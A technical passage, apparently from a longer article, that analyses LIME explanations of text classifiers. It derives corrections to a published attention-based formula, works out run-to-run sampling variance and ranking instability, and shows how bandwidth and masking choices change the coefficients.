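$$E\left[\frac{X}{Y}\right] \approx \frac{E[X]}{E[Y]} - \frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{E[Y]^2} + \frac{E[X]\,\text{Var}(Y)}{E[Y]^3}.$$

In the example, $X$ is always 1, so the covariance is zero. The variance of $Y$ is 2.25, which makes the last term 2.25/4.5³ = 0.025 and brings the estimate to 0.247.

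Lopardo and colleagues derive the variance of the denominator exactly. Let $\delta_u = g_u - g_{h,u}$ be the change in score when a word takes the place of the unknown-word token. With no repeated words,

$$\text{Var}_s(Y\mid j\notin S) = \frac{d\,s\,(d-s-1)}{(d-1)(d-2)}\left[\widehat{\text{Var}}(\delta) - \frac{(\delta_j - \bar\delta)^2}{d-1}\right],$$

where $\widehat{\text{Var}}(\delta)$ is the variance of the $\delta_u$ across the words of the text and $\bar\delta$ is their mean. For the three words it gives 1.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 2.25, as it should. If every word's score differs from the unknown-word score by the same amount, the variance is zero, because it then makes no difference which words LIME removes.

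The relative error shrinks as the text gets longer, because the variance of the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of words, while the square of the average total grows with the square of that number. Suppose 66 of 99 words have score 1 and 33 have score 4, the same mix as before, and LIME removes half of the words. The average total is about 148 and its variance about 50, so the shortcut is off by only 0.2%.

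This depends on many words being masked separately. Suppose the 33 positions with score 4 all hold the same word. LIME removes every occurrence together, so the total is either 198 or 99. These totals have the same two-to-one ratio as 6 and 3 in the three-word text, so the error is again 11%. If instead one word's score equals that of the other 98 together, masking it roughly halves the total, and the error is also about 11% however long the text is.

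The theorem excludes both cases because it requires distinct words and scores that all stay between two fixed positive constants as the text grows. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that some repetition is harmless as long as no word occurs too often relative to the length of the text. LIME can avoid the problem by treating each occurrence as a separate word, but it then has to estimate more coefficients.

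### The size of the error and a misprinted exponent

Under the theorem's assumptions, $E[Y]$ is of order $T_{\max}$ and the variance of $Y$ is at most of that order. The variance term in the expansion is therefore at most of order $T_{\max}/T_{\max}^3 = T_{\max}^{-2}$. The covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is at most of order $T_{\max}^{1/2}$, so the covariance term is at most of order $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$. Since an attention weight is of order $1/T_{\max}$, the relative error for a single position is at most of order $T_{\max}^{-1/2}$, or about 6% at the 256 positions used in the experiments, ignoring constants.

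That bound is loose. With $s$ fixed, keeping one word makes each of the others slightly less likely to stay, which offsets most of the covariance. The covariance stays bounded as the text grows, so the covariance term is also of order $T_{\max}^{-2}$.

Treating $D(r)$ as constant in the integral causes a separate error of order $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-2}$. Relative to the leading term, the error is of order $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-1}$, which is the fraction of positions that the text fills. This fraction is 0.39 for a 99-word review in a 256-position model, so in practice the assumption that padding far outnumbers the text is more doubtful than the use of a ratio of averages.

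The theorem as printed gives the error as

$$O\left(T_{\max}^{(2-\varepsilon)\,\vee\,3/2}\right),$$

where $\vee$ means the larger of the two numbers. The exponent is positive, so the permitted error would grow with the length of the text. At 256 positions it would be at least 4,096, against a leading term of about 0.004, and the theorem would rule out nothing. The derivation in the appendix has $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$ from the ratio and $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-2}$ from the integral. The larger of these counts, so the exponent should read $\max(\varepsilon-2,\,-3/2)$. Putting a minus sign in front of the printed exponent would not be enough, because that would select the smaller error.

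### Two corrections to the formula

Even with the exponent repaired, the theorem doesn't hold as stated. A small example is enough to show it. Let every position have score 1 and value 1, including the padding and the unknown-word token, except for one word with score 3 and value 2. With 100 positions, the output is (99 + 6)/102 = 1.029 when that word is present and 1 when LIME masks it. No other word makes any difference. The model is an exact linear function of the one word's presence, so its limit coefficient is 0.029 at any bandwidth. The theorem gives

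$$\tfrac32\left(\tfrac{6}{102} - \tfrac{1}{100}\right) = 0.073 .$$

Adding positions does not help, because the true coefficient is about $3/T_{\max}$ and the theorem's is about $7.5/T_{\max}$. The gap between them is therefore of the same order as the leading term.

Part of the excess comes from the factor of 3/2. Lopardo and colleagues weight every $s$ equally when they average over the number of removed words. LIME does draw $s$ uniformly, but the average in question is only over masks that keep word $j$, and a word is more likely to survive when few words go. Of the three incomplete versions of "Not bad overall" that contain "not", two lack one word and only one lacks two. In general, the probability of $s$ removals given that $j$ stays is

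$$P(s \mid j\notin S) = \frac{2(d-s)}{d(d-1)} .$$

For a long text, this gives the removed share $r$ a density of $2(1-r)$ instead of a uniform one. If the denominator is nearly constant, the integral changes from $\int_0^1 r\,dr = \tfrac12$ to $\int_0^1 2r(1-r)\,dr = \tfrac13$, and multiplying by 3 gives a factor of 1. Mardaoui and Garreau found an exact coefficient of 1 for a one-word model, which requires the same factor. The January 2025 slides still have 3/2.

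Replacing 3/2 by 1 lowers the example's coefficient to 0.049, still well above 0.029. The rest of the gap comes from a small difference in the denominator that Lopardo and colleagues ignored. Because word $j$ is certain to stay, the average total is $D(r) + r(g_j - g_{h,j})$ rather than $D(r)$. Ignoring the difference changes the result at each position only by order $T_{\max}^{-2}$. But the prediction sums over $T_{\max}$ positions, and the omission shifts all of them in a related way, so the total change is of order $1/T_{\max}$, the same order as the coefficient.

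A LIME coefficient shouldn't change when the same constant is added to every value, since the attention weights add up to 1 and the whole output simply shifts by that constant. The printed formula does change, whenever a word and the unknown-word token receive different attention. Restoring the missing part of the denominator cures this. With both corrections, and $\bar v$ for the average output over masked texts, the formula becomes

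$$\beta_j \approx \alpha_j\,(v_j - \bar v) - \alpha_{h,j}\,(v_{h,j} - \bar v).$$

In the example $\bar v$ is very nearly 1, and the formula gives 0.029.

The missing term accounts for the attention a word takes from the rest of the text, which affects the output even if the word's own value is zero. Lopardo and colleagues conclude from their formula that attention to a word does not influence its explanation when the last layer reduces its value to zero, but this is true only if the average output is also near zero. If the special word in the example had value 0 instead of 2, masking it would raise the output from 0.97 to 1, and LIME would give it a coefficient of −0.03. The paper's formula for the gradient of the network does contain the difference between a word's value and the average value.

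An analyst who knows the scores and values can replace the integral with a sum. For each $s$, they compute the ratio of averages with the complete denominator and multiply it by the probability above, then add up the results over the $d-1$ possible values of $s$. The sum doesn't need the assumption about padding, and it can include the default bandwidth because LIME's weights depend only on the number of removed words. The remaining error comes from the ratio step. For the first of the three words without padding, the sum gives an average attention weight of 0.26, where the exact value is 0.28.

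### The unknown-word token as the point of comparison

The formula uses both the score and the value of the unknown-word token. Lopardo and colleagues noted that a word's coefficient is near zero when its attention times its value matches the token's, and concluded that the token's embedding (the vector that represents it in the network) should be chosen carefully. After the corrections, the coefficient still depends on the token, but in a different way.

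In their model the token also fills the padding. If padding makes up most of the input and the token's value changes little from one position to the next, the average output $\bar v$ is close to the token's own value $v_h$, and the corrected formula shortens to

$$\beta_j \approx \alpha_j\,(v_j - v_h).$$

LIME then measures the difference between a word's value and the unknown-word token's value, scaled by the attention the word receives. A word whose value equals the token's gets a coefficient near zero even if the network attends to it strongly. The printed formula would give such a word a nonzero coefficient unless its attention also matched the token's.

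Changing the value of the unknown-word token can reverse the sign of an explanation. In the 100-position example, suppose the text has only a few words and the token's value rises from 1 to 2.5, both in the padding and wherever it replaces a word. The special word still has score 3 and value 2, but its coefficient falls from 0.029 to about −0.015 because the word now lowers the output relative to the token. Every word's coefficient shifts in proportion to the attention that word receives, so the ranking can change too.

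Most transformer software excludes padding from attention. The average output then lies between the output for the text and the output for the unknown-word token, and moves towards the unknown-word output as LIME removes more words. No single product of attention and value describes the coefficient, so the sum over $s$ is a better way to compute it.

### Tests on film reviews

Lopardo and colleagues trained their single-layer network on the IMDB film reviews, with 256 positions and 20,000 training texts. For one review of 99 tokens, classified as negative, they compared the theorem's predictions with five runs of LIME at its default settings. They describe the match as very good. The plot shows ten words, including "awful" and "amazing", on an axis from −1.5 to 1.

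They also measured the error over the whole test set of 25,000 reviews, without excluding repeated words. For each review they computed the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) between LIME's coefficients and the predicted ones. The mean was 0.808 and the standard deviation 0.219. Spread evenly over 99 words, a distance of 0.808 would put each coefficient off by about 0.08, which is small next to a coefficient of 1, but if it fell mostly on two or three words, the error on those words would be serious. A formula whose values are 1.5 times too large would also produce this distance if LIME's coefficients had an L2 length of 1.6, which is plausible given the range of the plot.

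The formula may match the plot despite its two faults because the missing term is small and the factor of 3/2 is roughly right by coincidence. The missing term is proportional to the average output on masked texts, which could well be near zero for a balanced sentiment classifier. If words receive much higher scores than the padding, the denominator shrinks noticeably as LIME removes words, and the remaining words count for more. For a 99-word review in 256 positions whose words score on average five times as high as the unknown-word token, the correct large-bandwidth multiplier is about 1.5 rather than 1. At the default bandwidth it would be somewhat lower. This explanation is a guess about the trained network. The tests can't confirm it because they compare the formula only with finished LIME coefficients, which also reflect the default bandwidth. Averaging thousands of masked predictions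 that keep a given word would test the expectation itself.

### More than one layer

The derivation works only if each word's score and value have two possible settings, one when the word is present and another when LIME masks it. This fails in a second attention layer, where each position already holds a mixture of the whole text, so masking any word changes the query and every score and value. Real transformers also pass the mixtures through nonlinear functions between layers and add each layer's input to its output (a skip connection). Lopardo and colleagues leave all of this out. They also assume that tokens are whole words, whereas most language models split words into smaller pieces, and they list that mismatch among the questions for later work.

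They trained one deeper classifier on the same reviews, with six layers of six heads and an accuracy of 82.22%. For the 99-token review, they compared LIME's coefficients with the average attention weights in the first layer. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. They attribute the negative sign to the review being negative. A correlation of 0.672 accounts for about 45% of the variation, and it comes from a single review. The comparison also doesn't test how well the formula extends to six layers, because it used only attention weights and the formula shows that values matter too.

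The slides of January 2025 still list skip connections, nonlinearities and further layers as future work. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), by other researchers, addresses a related problem in which random vectors are inserted into a language model's input. It splits the output of one attention head exactly into a part from the real tokens and a part from the random ones. The same algebra separates kept words from masked ones. The output is the average over kept words times their share of attention, plus the average over masked positions times the remaining share. This split applies to one head at a time, and the paper expressly does not offer it as an account of how the effect spreads through a full transformer.

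*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) avoids the difficulty by replacing the masked predictions with a simpler quantity, a combination of attention weights and their positive gradients, and computing Shapley values from that. Because this substitute is linear, the usual sum over exponentially many sets of words reduces to an expression that is quick to compute. The method assumes that attention is the main route by which information reaches the output. The resulting scores are exact for the substitute, but the calculation never uses the model's expected prediction with words missing.

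Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) question LIME's linear fit in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They proved that a single-layer transformer without position information can't behave as a sum of separate word scores, except in trivial cases. Repeating a word three times gives the same output as the word alone, because attention averages the identical values, whereas a sum of word scores would triple. They propose explaining such models with two numbers per word, one for its own effect and one for how much weight it gets alongside other words. These correspond to the value and the attention score of a single head, which LIME merges into one coefficient.

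Their result is consistent with the near-linear behaviour that Lopardo and colleagues rely on. Replacing a word with a token keeps the input the same length, and in a long padded text each word contributes so little to the total score that its effect barely depends on the other words. LIME deletes words by default, which shortens the input. In a short text without padding, each remaining word then gets a much larger share of the attention.

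## How much a coefficient varies from run to run

The attention formula returns the same coefficients every time, but LIME's coefficients vary between runs on the same text, even though the model always gives the same prediction for a particular masked text. They vary because LIME draws different masks each time and no single linear function fits the predictions for all of them. Both conditions are necessary, and how poorly the linear function fits determines how much a coefficient varies.

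### Misfit acts like noise

At the default bandwidth, LIME's limiting line for "Not bad overall" predicts 0.66 for "not bad", where the classifier outputs 0.80, and 0.48 for "not overall", where the classifier outputs 0.40. Each run draws a different mix of masked texts, so each gets a slightly different line. If a run draws "not bad" more often than expected, the line rises at that point, which raises the coefficients of "not" and "bad".

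Statisticians know this effect from ordinary regression. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) fitted a line to each of two sets of five noiseless points drawn from the same curve. The two lines differed when the curve was bent and were identical when it was straight.

A straight line corresponds here to a model whose output is an exact sum of separate word effects, $f(X) = \beta^{\top}z$. The list of masked predictions is then $y = Z\beta$, and without the ridge penalty LIME's solution is

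$$\hat\beta_n = (Z^{\top}WZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}W\,Z\beta = \beta .$$

Without the penalty, LIME returns $\beta$ exactly for any set of masks varied enough to make $Z^{\top}WZ$ invertible, so the sampling variance is zero. With the penalty, it returns $\beta - \lambda(Z^{\top}WZ + \lambda I)^{-1}\beta$. The correction depends on the masks but is negligible at the default settings.

Sampling variance therefore measures what the linear fit misses, and it can differ between models with the same coefficients. The three models that all give "not" and "good" a coefficient of one half at large bandwidth are an example. For the model that adds up separate word effects, repeated runs return one half every time, apart from the effect of the penalty. For the model that needs both words and the model that needs either, the coefficients vary from run to run by the same amount, because the two models' residuals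 are equal in size and opposite in sign. A user who saw only the spread could tell that the words interact, but not whether the model needs both words or either one.

### Deriving the variance

Let $\delta_i = y_i - \beta^{\top}z_i$ be the residual of masked text $i$ from the limiting line. Substituting $y = Z\beta + \delta$ into the least-squares solution gives

$$\hat\beta_n - \beta = \left(\tfrac1n Z^{\top}WZ\right)^{-1}\;\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\delta_i\,z_i .$$

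The matrix in brackets approaches $\Sigma$. The sum is an average of $n$ independent terms, each with mean zero, because the limiting line is the best weighted fit. By the central limit theorem, the coefficients are approximately normal around their limits for large $n$, with covariance matrix

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_n) \approx \frac1n\,\Sigma^{-1}\,E\!\left[\pi^2\delta^2 zz^{\top}\right]\Sigma^{-1}.$$

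Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, with $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the bread. Buja and colleagues give it for unweighted regression, where $\pi = 1$, and separate the contribution of noise in the response from that of nonlinearity. LIME's deterministic model leaves only the second. (Filling gaps with randomly drawn words would bring noise back.)

The formula simplifies if the bandwidth is so large that every weight is 1 and the residual variance is constant. For a deterministic model, constant residual variance means that the average squared residual, $\sigma^2$, does not depend on which words are present. The middle matrix of the sandwich is then $\sigma^2\Sigma$, and the covariance matrix becomes $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}/n$.

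One can find the diagonal of $\Sigma^{-1}$ without inverting the matrix. Under constant residual variance, the variance of a coefficient is $\sigma^2$ divided by $n$ times the variance its own variable retains once the other variables are known. In a long text, the other words show almost exactly what fraction $t$ LIME removed. Given $t$, word $j$ is present with probability $1-t$, so its presence has variance $t(1-t)$. LIME draws $t$ roughly uniformly, and the average is

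$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac16, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_j) \approx \frac{6\sigma^2}{n}.$$

When each word is masked by an independent coin toss, the other words give no information about whether word $j$ is masked. Its mask indicator therefore keeps its full variance of 1/4, and the factor of 6 becomes 4. For the same residual variance, text LIME needs 50% more masked texts than coin-toss masking to estimate a coefficient equally well.

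Mardaoui and Garreau's inverse matrix gives the exact multiplier for a text with $d$ distinct words, $6(d^2-2d+3)/(d^2-1)$. It is 5.7 for 35 words and approaches 6 as $d$ grows. The off-diagonal entries are about $-6/d$, so the errors in two coefficients are almost independent, and the difference between the coefficients has a variance of about $12\sigma^2/n$.

Besides the two assumptions about weights and residuals, these results need independent masks, many more masked texts than distinct words, a negligible ridge penalty and no word selection.

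### When the residuals are uneven

Constant residual variance is a convenient assumption that rarely holds exactly. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) gives the usual justification for the short formula, which is that the true relationship is linear and the noise has the same variance everywhere. In LIME's case, if the true relationship were linear, there would be no residuals.

For the model that needs both "not" and "good", the limiting line in a long text at large bandwidth has intercept −1/6 and a coefficient of 1/2 for each word. The residual is 1/6 when both words are present or both are missing, and −1/3 when only one is present. Each of these three cases occurs in a third of LIME's samples, so the average squared residual is 1/18 and $\sigma$ is 0.24.

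The short formula gives every coefficient a variance of $0.33/n$. The sandwich formula gives $0.47/n$ for "not" and "good" and $0.37/n$ for every other word. The variance for "not" and "good" is 40% higher than under the short formula because the residual is largest when exactly one of the two words is left unmasked, and those masks also carry the most information about each word's separate effect. At 5,000 masked texts, the standard error (the typical deviation of a coefficient from its limit) is 0.0097 for "not" and "good" and 0.0086 for the other words.

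The coefficients of words the model ignores vary from run to run almost as much as those of words it uses. If a text contains 30 ignored words, the largest of their coefficients in a typical run is about 0.02 in absolute value. A word whose real effect is smaller than this can easily rank below some of the ignored words.

The short formula can overstate or understate how much a coefficient varies. Buja and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, and the sandwich standard errors of the slopes ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the conventional ones. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, suggest the standard regression formulas for LIME coefficients, assuming normal errors. The sandwich version is safer and needs no more model calls. A user can estimate it from one run by replacing $\delta$ with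 the observed residuals and the expectations with sample averages.

### From standard errors to rankings

For a residual standard deviation of 0.2, a little below that of the two-word model, the short formula gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{6 \times 0.04 / 5000} \approx 0.007$$

at LIME's default sample size, and 0.022 with 500 masked texts. A coefficient of 0.30 would usually come out between 0.286 and 0.314 in a default run, which is accurate enough for almost any use.

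The order of the words is much less reliable. Suppose two words have limit coefficients of 0.31 and 0.30. The estimated gap between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{12 \times 0.04/5000} = 0.0098$, about as large as the true gap. Under the normal approximation, the weaker word ranks first with probability $\Phi(-0.01/0.0098) \approx 0.15$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

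| | 500 masked texts | 5,000 masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one coefficient | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Chance that a run reverses the two words | 37% | 15% |
| Chance that two runs disagree on their order | 47% | 26% |

A small error in the coefficients is enough to reverse the order of two words whose coefficients are close, and a text of ordinary length has many such pairs. Lowering the chance of reversal to 5% would take about 13,000 masked texts for this pair, and about 52,000 for a pair with half the gap. In the two-word model, "not" and "good" have equal limit coefficients, so no number of masked texts would make their order reliable.

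A user sees only the estimated gap, not the true one. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, worked out what an observed gap implies for the next run. Both runs contain sampling error, so the difference between their estimates has twice the variance of either estimate. Zhou and colleagues apply this to the correlations that the lasso uses to pick features, but the same step works for coefficients. In this example, if a default run shows a gap of 0.01, the next run has about a 24% chance of reversing it, or 41% if both runs use 500 masked texts.

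They also show the effect on tabular breast cancer data. They explained one prediction of a 500-tree random forest 100 times, drawing 1,000 samples and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every list, and their order changed between runs. Lasso selection contributed to this variation because it can admit spurious features, so the result doesn't measure the variance of the coefficients alone.

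Goldwasser and Hooker argue that users often act on the ranking. Their example is a scientist who predicts disease risk from a genetic profile and then studies the genes with the highest scores. LIME's readers also see a short ranked list. A word that moves from tenth to eleventh place disappears from a ten-word explanation, even if its coefficient has hardly changed.

Run-to-run variation also sets a baseline for comparing explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests whether grouping numerical features into bins changes LIME's scores on tabular data. The scores changed in all six conditions, but the change exceeded the variation between reruns of LIME on the original set-up in only two. Rankings also differed more between two reruns of the original than between the original and binned versions. However, the original and binned runs shared a random seed,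 while the reruns used different ones. The comparison therefore shows that binning has a small effect relative to LIME's noise, but not that it has no effect.

Running text LIME on the same masked texts for two models makes small differences between their coefficients easier to detect. The fit is linear in the predictions, so the difference between the coefficients is exactly the coefficient LIME would give for the difference between the models' predictions. Its sampling error depends only on how badly a linear function fits that difference, so two nearly identical models can each have noisy coefficients even when the difference between them is estimated precisely.

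### What the weights cost

At ordinary bandwidths the masked texts count unequally, and a text with weight 0.01 contributes little. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted texts that would estimate an average with the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}.$$

For a long text at the default bandwidth, the average weight is 0.50 and the average squared weight is 0.38, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $0.66n$. The default 5,000 masked texts are equivalent to about 3,300 equally weighted ones.

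This is only a rough guide for coefficients, because texts also differ in how much they reveal about individual words. A text missing a single word gets nearly full weight, but it carries little information about the words that stayed. The sandwich formula takes both effects into account. With constant residual variance, it replaces the 6 by

$$\frac{E[\pi^2\,t(1-t)]}{\left(E[\pi\,t(1-t)]\right)^2}.$$

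For a long text and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, this gives:

| Bandwidth | $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ | Multiplier | Standard error at $n = 5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 67 | 0.023 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.66 | 8.2 | 0.008 |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 6.9 | 0.007 |
| very large | 1 | 6 | 0.007 |

At the default bandwidth, the chance of reversing the order of two words whose coefficients differ by 0.01 rises from 15% to 19% with 5,000 masked texts, and from 37% to 39% with 500. The effect is modest until the bandwidth gets small. At 0.05, most of the weight falls on texts missing only a few words, and the variance is eleven times as high as with equal weights. Mardaoui and Garreau noticed that LIME's coefficients for a small decision tree seemed more spread out at that setting. However, the residuals may also change with the bandwidth. A linear model has less to fit when nearly complete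 texts get most of the weight, so the residuals for those texts may shrink and offset part of the increase in variance.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) gives a variance formula for coin-toss masks, $4s^2/(\bar\pi n)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight and $s^2$ is the average of the squared residuals, each multiplied by its weight. The factor of 4 is as expected. If the residuals are equally large everywhere, $s^2$ equals $\bar\pi\sigma^2$, so the weights cancel. The formula then gives $4\sigma^2/n$, which includes no extra variance from the weighting, even though it divides by $\bar\pi$.

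The reason is that Slack and colleagues assume a text's residual variance is inversely proportional to its weight, which treats low-weight texts as less reliable. This assumption hardly matters when coin tosses decide which of many features to keep, because nearly every mask keeps about half of them and the weights are almost equal. Text LIME's weights vary widely, so applying the assumption to its masks at the default bandwidth gives a multiplier of 6.0 instead of the sandwich formula's 8.2, and the standard error is about 14% too small.

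### The finite-sample guarantee

The variance formulas are approximations for large $n$ and don't say how large $n$ has to be. Mardaoui and Garreau proved a result that holds at any finite sample size. Suppose the model's output never exceeds $M$ in absolute value. Then, ignoring numerical constants, the whole vector of coefficients lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

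$$n \gtrsim \max\left\{M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

At the default bandwidth $\nu = 0.25$, the first exponential is $e^{160}$, or about $3 \times 10^{69}$. A text with 35 distinct words has only about 34 billion possible removed sets, but for a probability output, a distance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound with its constants requires more than $10^{96}$ masked texts.

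The variance formula gives a very different answer for the same task. With a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the distance between LIME's coefficients and their limit is typically about 0.05 at 5,000 masked texts, and fewer than 2,000 texts would be enough to meet the target of 0.1. The guarantee proves that LIME converges for any bounded model, but it isn't practical for choosing $n$.

Most of the excess comes from one step in the proof. To show that $\Sigma$ is safely invertible, Mardaoui and Garreau replace the weights with their smallest possible value, $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$. At the default bandwidth this is 0.0003, while the average weight is about 0.5. The replacement enters the proof several times and leads to a lower bound of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ for $c_d$, a quantity by which the inverse matrix is divided. For 35 words at the default bandwidth, the actual value of $c_d$ is about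 0.33.

The bound's dependence on text length is also too pessimistic. Even without the exponential, the bound would require nearly $10^{27}$ masked texts. Mardaoui and Garreau conjectured that its dependence on $d$ could be improved, and they saw no loss of accuracy between a review with 29 distinct words and one with 52. The large-sample variance supports their conjecture, since the multiplier for a single coefficient barely changes with $d$.

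Bounds for other versions of LIME are similarly loose. For images, where a coin toss decides whether each feature is masked, Garreau and Mardaoui obtained $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$. They regarded the improvement over text as an artefact of the proof, not a reason to draw fewer samples. *GLIME* (2023), which also analyses coin-toss masks, has a factor of $d^5\,2^{4d}$. For 50 features, this is about $5 \times 10^{68}$, compared with $8 \times 10^{11}$ for $d^7$. A better way to choose $n$ is to estimate the residual variance from a few hundred masked texts and put it into the variance formula. At the default bandwidth, with a residual standard deviation of 0.2, a standard error of 0.005 requires about 13,000 masked texts.

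## How LIME's settings change the explanation

The number of masked texts is the only LIME setting that does not change the limit coefficients. Every other setting can change both the limit and the sampling variance, so two runs that differ in those settings can produce different explanations no matter how many masked texts each one uses.

| Setting | Limit coefficient | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|
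| Number of masked texts | No effect, though with few texts the ridge penalty shrinks the estimates | Inversely proportional to the number |
| Bandwidth | Changes, unless the model is an exact sum of word effects | Higher at small bandwidths |
| Distribution of the number of removed words | Changes, with the same exception | Lowest when about half the words stay |
| Repeated words removed together or one by one | Each coefficient refers to something different | Similar per coefficient, but there are more coefficients |
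| Word selection | The selected words' coefficients shift | Words near the cut-off enter and leave the list |

### Bandwidth

In a long text, a word's limit coefficient is a weighted average of its effect at different levels of masking. Let $q$ be the share of words that stay. Let $\Delta_j(q)$ be the average change in the prediction when word $j$ joins a random selection containing a share $q$ of the other words. At a given $q$, word $j$ is present with probability $q$, so its presence has variance $q(1-q)$. Apart from terms that shrink like $1/d$, least squares then gives

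$$\beta_j \approx \frac{\int_0^1 w(q)\,q(1-q)\,\Delta_j(q)\,dq}{\int_0^1 w(q)\,q(1-q)\,dq}, \qquad w(q) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt q)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ appears only in the weight $w$. It determines how complete the text is, on average, when LIME measures a word's effect.

| Bandwidth | Average share of the other words present |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% |
| 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.25 (default) | 63% |
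| 0.35 | 58% |
| very large | 50% |

If a word's effect depends on which other words are present, changing the bandwidth can change the sign of its coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth. It was negative near 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes LIME's default.

For example, suppose a word lowers a model's output by 0.08 when a certain partner word is present and raises it by 0.20 when the partner is missing. If the partner is present with probability $q$, the word's average effect is $0.20 - 0.28q$. The limit coefficient is about −0.02 at a bandwidth of 0.1, +0.02 at the default, and +0.06 at very large bandwidths. All three values correctly describe the same model at different levels of masking.

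Sampling noise can also flip a sign. With 500 masked texts and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the variance formula implies that about 29% of runs at a bandwidth of 0.1 would give this word a positive coefficient, and about 19% of runs at the default would give it a negative one. With 50,000 masked texts, almost every run at 0.1 would be negative and almost every run at the default positive. The extra samples make runs at the same bandwidth agree, but the two bandwidths still disagree because they have different targets.

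Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to set the bandwidth and thought the default unsatisfactory in many respects. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that there is no widely accepted criterion for real data, where the true structure is unknown. In its simulation, smaller bandwidths recovered the structure more clearly. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* found sign changes in tabular data too, but recommended large bandwidths, partly because all the tabular coefficients vanish at small ones. That reason is weaker for text, where only the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero and its effect is still small at a bandwidth of 0.05.

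*OptiLIME* (2020) found on tabular data that a wider bandwidth made explanations more stable across repeated runs but worsened the linear model's fit. For text, the variance formula also favours wide bandwidths, but widening the bandwidth moves the measurement away from the complete text, whose prediction the user wants to understand.

The choice does not always matter to a reader. For their small decision tree, Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME ranked the words in the same order at 0.05 and 0.35 as at the default.

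### How many words go missing

LIME draws the number of removed words uniformly. A different distribution would multiply $w(q)$ by its density in both integrals. The limit depends only on the product of density and weight, so drawing few half-empty texts affects it in the same way as drawing many and giving them little weight. The two options differ in sampling variance, and some redesigned samplers use this difference.

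If independent fair coin tosses decide which words stay, nearly every mask of a long text keeps about half the words. LIME then measures each word's effect at $q = 0.5$, whatever the bandwidth. If each word is instead kept with probability 0.9, LIME gives each word a coefficient of 0.9 rather than 0.5 when the model needs two words together. The explanation better describes how the model behaves near the complete text, but the variance multiplier $1/(q(1-q))$ rises from 4 to 11 because only about a tenth of the masks remove any given word. *RoPE-LIME* (2026), a method for language models, uses sparse masks to reduce the number of model calls.

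One test on tabular data shows how much the sampling distribution can matter. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) explained 250 predictions of random forests trained on the Adult census data, with six features such as age, occupation and marital status. Every explanation used 1,500 samples and LIME's own weighting and ridge fit, and only the way of generating the samples changed.

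The reference configuration resampled complete records from the 150 training cases most similar to the one being explained. A second draw from the same cases measured ordinary sampling noise. Three others shuffled the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all of them, which broke the links between features. The last configuration used LIME's built-in generator for tabular data.

| Sampling configuration | Top feature differs from the reference | Mean distance between coefficients | Mean squared error on nearby real cases |
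|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | – | 0.0064 |
| Second draw | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.0066 |
| Native LIME | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.0172 |

Native LIME and the reference disagreed on the top feature 90.0% of the time. Two methods picking at random from six features would disagree 83% of the time, so the two agreed no more often than chance. Burger compared native LIME with the reference, not with a second native run, so the 90.0% doesn't measure how much native LIME varies between reruns. The 8.0% for the second draw measures noise in the reference configuration.

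The comparison also can't show which aspect of native LIME caused the difference. LIME's generator adds Gaussian noise to numerical features and draws categories from their overall frequencies, so its samples differ from the reference in their spread, the population they come from and the links between features. Burger declined to attribute the result to any one of these differences. A detector for unusual records flagged 35.9% of native LIME's samples, against 4.2% for the reference and 10.1% for real held-out cases.

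The shuffled configurations are easier to interpret. Shuffling all the columns changed the top feature two and a half times as often as a second draw did, while the error on nearby cases barely changed. A good fit therefore doesn't show which coefficients are right. These percentages don't apply to text LIME, which has no population of records to resample. But its coefficients also depend on the sampling distribution, because the best linear fit to a nonlinear model depends on where the model is sampled.

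### Repeated words

By default, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together and gives them one coefficient. Suppose "good" occurs three times and a model outputs 1 if the word appears at least once. The coefficient is then 1. If LIME instead treats each occurrence separately, an occurrence matters only when the other two are missing, so its effect is $(1-q)^2$. Each occurrence then gets a coefficient of 0.30 at very large bandwidths and 0.16 at the default, so the word that determines the prediction could rank below several less important ones.

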